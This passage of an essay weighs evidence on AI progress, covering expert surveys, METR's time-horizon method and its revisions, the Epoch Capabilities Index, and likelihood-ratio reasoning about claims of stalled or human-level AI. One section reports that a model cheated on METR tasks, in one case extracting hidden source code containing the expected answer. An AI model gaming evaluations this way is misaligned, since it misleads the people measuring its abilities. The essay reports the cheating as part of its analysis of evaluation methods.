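This is good evidence about the answers on risk, but less direct evidence about dates, because a researcher could ignore the survey for reasons that have nothing to do with risk, such as thinking that all long-range forecasts are silly. AI Impacts found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others, and were somewhat less likely to reply. Correcting for their lower response rate would move the date earlier, though probably not by much.

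Delay is a more serious problem for the newest edition. Its respondents answered 21 months before publication, when reasoning models had been available for only a few months. ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 did not yet exist. The date of 2042 reflects, at best, opinion as of December 2024, though someone who read the results in September 2026 might take it as current.

New evidence can change forecasters' minds within weeks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how its forecasters reacted to a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI itself causing most of the acceleration. In August the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would arrive before 2029. By 10 November they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies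 deliberately slowed down. They are a small group who work together, they wrote the post quickly, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace plausible. Their change of mind is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general now believe, but it shows that forecasts can change a lot in less time than AI Impacts took to publish.

### What to ask experts

A survey is the right way to find out what experts believe. The 2023 results show that some serious researchers expect human-level AI soon and others don't. The averaged forecast gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their views on this differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". A government that has to plan for several possible futures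 can use that spread of opinion, even if it doesn't know which respondents are right.

Repeated surveys can also show which way opinion is moving, provided they keep the same wording and invite the same kind of people. They are much worse at predicting when a distant, loosely defined event will happen, since asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" can delay the forecast date by more years than all the progress since 2016 has brought it forward.

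Surveys are a poor substitute for testing what AI can do now. The 22.3% of researchers who say that AGI exists and the 77.7% who don't may agree about every test result and differ only over what counts as AGI. Experts are more useful here for choosing the tasks and judging the work, as professionals did in GDPval.

Hanson asked people to judge their field as they had defined it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas where progress has been great. Researchers could improve on his question by listing a hundred tasks in each subfield today, with a human standard for each, and counting the successes in five years. Experts would still have to agree on the tasks, but nobody would have to remember how far the field had come.

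## How should the different kinds of evidence be weighed in judging a trend?

Counting successes on the same hundred tasks now and in five years would give only two points on a trend, too few to distinguish steady improvement from one sudden jump.

Researchers also need to use comparable tasks and the same harness, number of attempts and scoring at every date, and to state their uncertainty. If two scores each have a margin of error of five points, the difference between them has a margin of about seven, so a rise from 60% to 66% may be due to chance.

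Few benchmarks last long enough to provide all this. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that most soon saturate, and that nobody can compare their scores with those on the harder tests that follow.

### METR's time horizon

METR avoids this problem by measuring the difficulty of every task in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model's own working time is usually much shorter.

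METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which works roughly like this:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person seconds and others more than eight hours.
2. Skilled people attempt most of them, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on estimates.
3. The model attempts each task six times.
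4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's horizon.
6. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and works out how long the horizon takes to double.

With *T* as the human time, *H* as the 50% horizon and *b* as the steepness, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ *H* − log₂ *T*)))

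In August 2025, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. Those two figures make *b* about 0.56, which gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80% horizon was about two and a half doublings behind the 50% one. If that gap stays the same and the horizons double every four months, models will reach 80% success on two-hour tasks about ten months after they reach 50%. METR doesn't give a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

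A 50% success rate is also an average over tasks with different success rates. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Is the horizon growing faster?

METR (2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled 5.9 times in 29 months, or once every 4.9 months. A line through all the leading models since 2023 gives a slightly shorter doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

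GPT-5 hadn't changed between the estimates of 137 and 214 minutes. METR had changed the tasks, and the revision altered the trend too:

| Period | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 109 days means the horizon grows tenfold in a year, and 89 days means seventeenfold. METR used mostly the same models for both estimates, so the choice of tasks accounts for much of that difference. But both sets of tasks show faster growth since 2024 than over the whole period.

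Part of the acceleration may come from the scale, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Marcus objected to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), and a re-analysis in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives this objection some support. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models made most of the first jump in 2023 and 2024, which probably made their progress look faster than it was. The scale works fairly well outside the range of two to 30 minutes, so this can't explain the growth since 2024.

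*Against the METR graph* (Witkin) argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed are a small, biased sample. Both are good reasons not to read a two-hour horizon as two hours of office work, but they are weaker reasons to doubt the trend. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the times for long tasks more than for short ones and so could change the doubling time.

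### Running out of long tasks

The newest models are the hardest to place on the chart. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When a model can do most of the long tasks, few tasks remain to show where its ability ends.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier. But the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours, and the low end would mean no improvement. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

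GPT-5.6 Sol added another problem, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
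| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than a year of progress even at the fastest measured pace. The lowest may understate Sol's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The highest gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, and any one of them quoted alone mostly reflects the choice of scoring rule.

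METR has since broadened its testing. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including one on conceptual arguments. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a larger update. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment. The new tasks were badly needed, but they make the latest results harder to compare with the old series.

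### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a different approach. Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, using a formula like the one for school tests:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from the published scores. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap.

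In an invented example with *s* set to 1, an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A middle model scores 90% on it and 20% on a hard benchmark, and a new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 70%. If the old model's capability is 0, the middle model's is 2.2 and the new model's is 4.4. The two steps are equal, although the first raised the score on the easy benchmark from 50% to 90% and the second raised the score on the hard one from 20% to 70%. The new model would be expected to score 99% on the easy benchmark, which would leave little room to show its lead.

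The index shows fairly rapid progress. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. A point has no meaning by itself, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 is one every 3.7 months. This is close to METR's own trend, but the match isn't independent confirmation because the rule was derived from models on METR's chart.

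Averaging benchmark scores removes errors only if they are unrelated. Suppose 40 benchmarks each have a typical error of ten points. If the errors are independent, the average will typically be off by 1.6 points. If they have a correlation of 0.3, it will be off by 5.6, and adding more benchmarks will barely help. Errors can be correlated because contamination and tuning can raise many scores at once. Nearly all benchmarks also leave out work that software can't mark, and averaging can't correct for that.

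The trend also depends on which models go into the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well.

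Outsiders can do little to settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, told readers that the debate needed far more concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

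### How much should each item count?

A good way to weigh mixed evidence is to ask how likely each item would be if capability had risen, and how likely if it hadn't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. An item with a ratio near 1 provides almost no evidence either way, however striking it is.

In this invented example, someone initially gives even odds that AI has become more capable over the past year. A benchmark score then goes up, an embarrassing failure spreads online, and a field trial succeeds. The researchers had pre-registered the trial by publishing the tasks and the definition of success beforehand.

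| Evidence | Chance if capability rose | Chance if it didn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gain | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Widely shared failure | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Success in the field trial | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |

Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 8.55 to 1, or a probability of about 90%. The field trial affects the odds most, while the failure barely changes them because somebody was nearly certain to find one either way. If the trial had failed, its ratio would have been 0.4/0.9 and the probability would have been 39%.

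Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether capability rose. Suppose the field trial used tasks much like the benchmark's, and the developer had tuned the model to that kind of task. A model that had improved only on the benchmark might then pass the trial 40% of the time instead of 10%. The trial's ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5, and the final probability from 90% to 68%.

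Double counting does more damage when there are many similar items. Ten independent benchmark gains, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability of 50% to 98%. If one round of tuning caused all ten, they count as one gain and raise it only to 60%. A long list of record scores in a product announcement should therefore be less persuasive than it looks, and so should a long thread of failures that all come from the same weakness, such as trouble counting letters.

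People will disagree about the numbers, but writing them down at least shows where, and it stops people from treating an item as strong evidence just because it's memorable.

### "Progress has stalled"

The best material for this claim comes from Naam, although he argues only that progress is much slower than the famous charts suggest. He estimates that, in real work inside AI companies, AI has an 80% success rate on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that the gap is widening. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had extrapolated the METR and Epoch trends.

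Some of the gap comes from the people METR timed, who were new to each task. An expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster, which would leave a gap of three or four times. That is still large, and it's a good reason not to extrapolate the charts to real jobs. But a low level isn't a stall, and the same company's records show rapid improvement. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' estimated success changed as follows between March and October 2026:

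| Human time for the research task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. However, the tasks weren't fixed, and staff may have learned which ones to hand over. If progress had stalled, those changes in the tasks might still produce such a large rise perhaps one time in ten. If progress had continued, a rise like this would be quite likely, say 80%. On these estimates, the rise is eight times as likely if progress had continued as if it had stalled.

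METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of changing tasks. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. It was a pilot with a single task, and METR calls such notes unpolished. Even so, a 1.8-fold speedup would be surprising if the newer model were no better. A likelihood ratio of 7 to 1 in favor of the newer model being better seems reasonable.

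The two results come from different companies' models and different methods, so multiplying them is probably fair. Together they count 56 to 1 against a stall. Someone who had been 90% sure of a stall would end up at about 14%, and someone who started at even odds would fall below 2%. My numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but only a much bigger error would make the claim credible.

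A better test would be to give the March and October models the same few hundred real tasks, with graders who don't know which model did the work. If the October models did no better, the claim would be worth taking seriously again. A year without movement on the Epoch index would also support it, if the benchmarks were still hard enough to show an improvement.

### "AI has reached general human level"

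Supporters of this claim can point out that GPT-6 Astra, using its memory features, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, and that graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to that of experienced professionals on GDPval. They can also cite *AI #196*, in which Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

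If that proof is right, it is an extraordinary achievement, but it is weak evidence that the system matches human ability across fields. Mathematicians had been trying to find a proof since 1859, so a system as good as a typical professional at everything would probably have failed too. The proof would show superhuman ability in one field. A system with very uneven abilities could produce it about as easily as a general one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

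Ordinary work is more informative here, because a generally capable system should be able to do it. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them, and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models. Nobody has published a human success rate on the same tasks, and people fail some of them too. But a research engineer who succeeded at a routine part of the job only a quarter of the time would probably lose the job. The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whole freelance projects, was only 15.8% in July.

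METR's November tests are also evidence against the claim that AI has general human ability. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The chance of getting no useful designs might be 5% if the claim were true and 60% if it were false, a ratio of 12 to 1 against it. But the ratio would be close to 1 to 1 if METR's staff would also reject nearly all designs by human applicants.

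On the evidence so far, the claim is very probably false if "general human level" means doing most non-physical jobs as well as the people who hold them. It may already be true under a looser definition, such as matching a trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

The most useful new evidence for the stricter claim would be a human baseline on tasks that require judgment, and results showing that AI meets it in many fields at once. Clients would also have to accept most of the complete projects AI delivers, and AI would have to manage nearly all of a random sample of people's daily work, including work with colleagues and customers.
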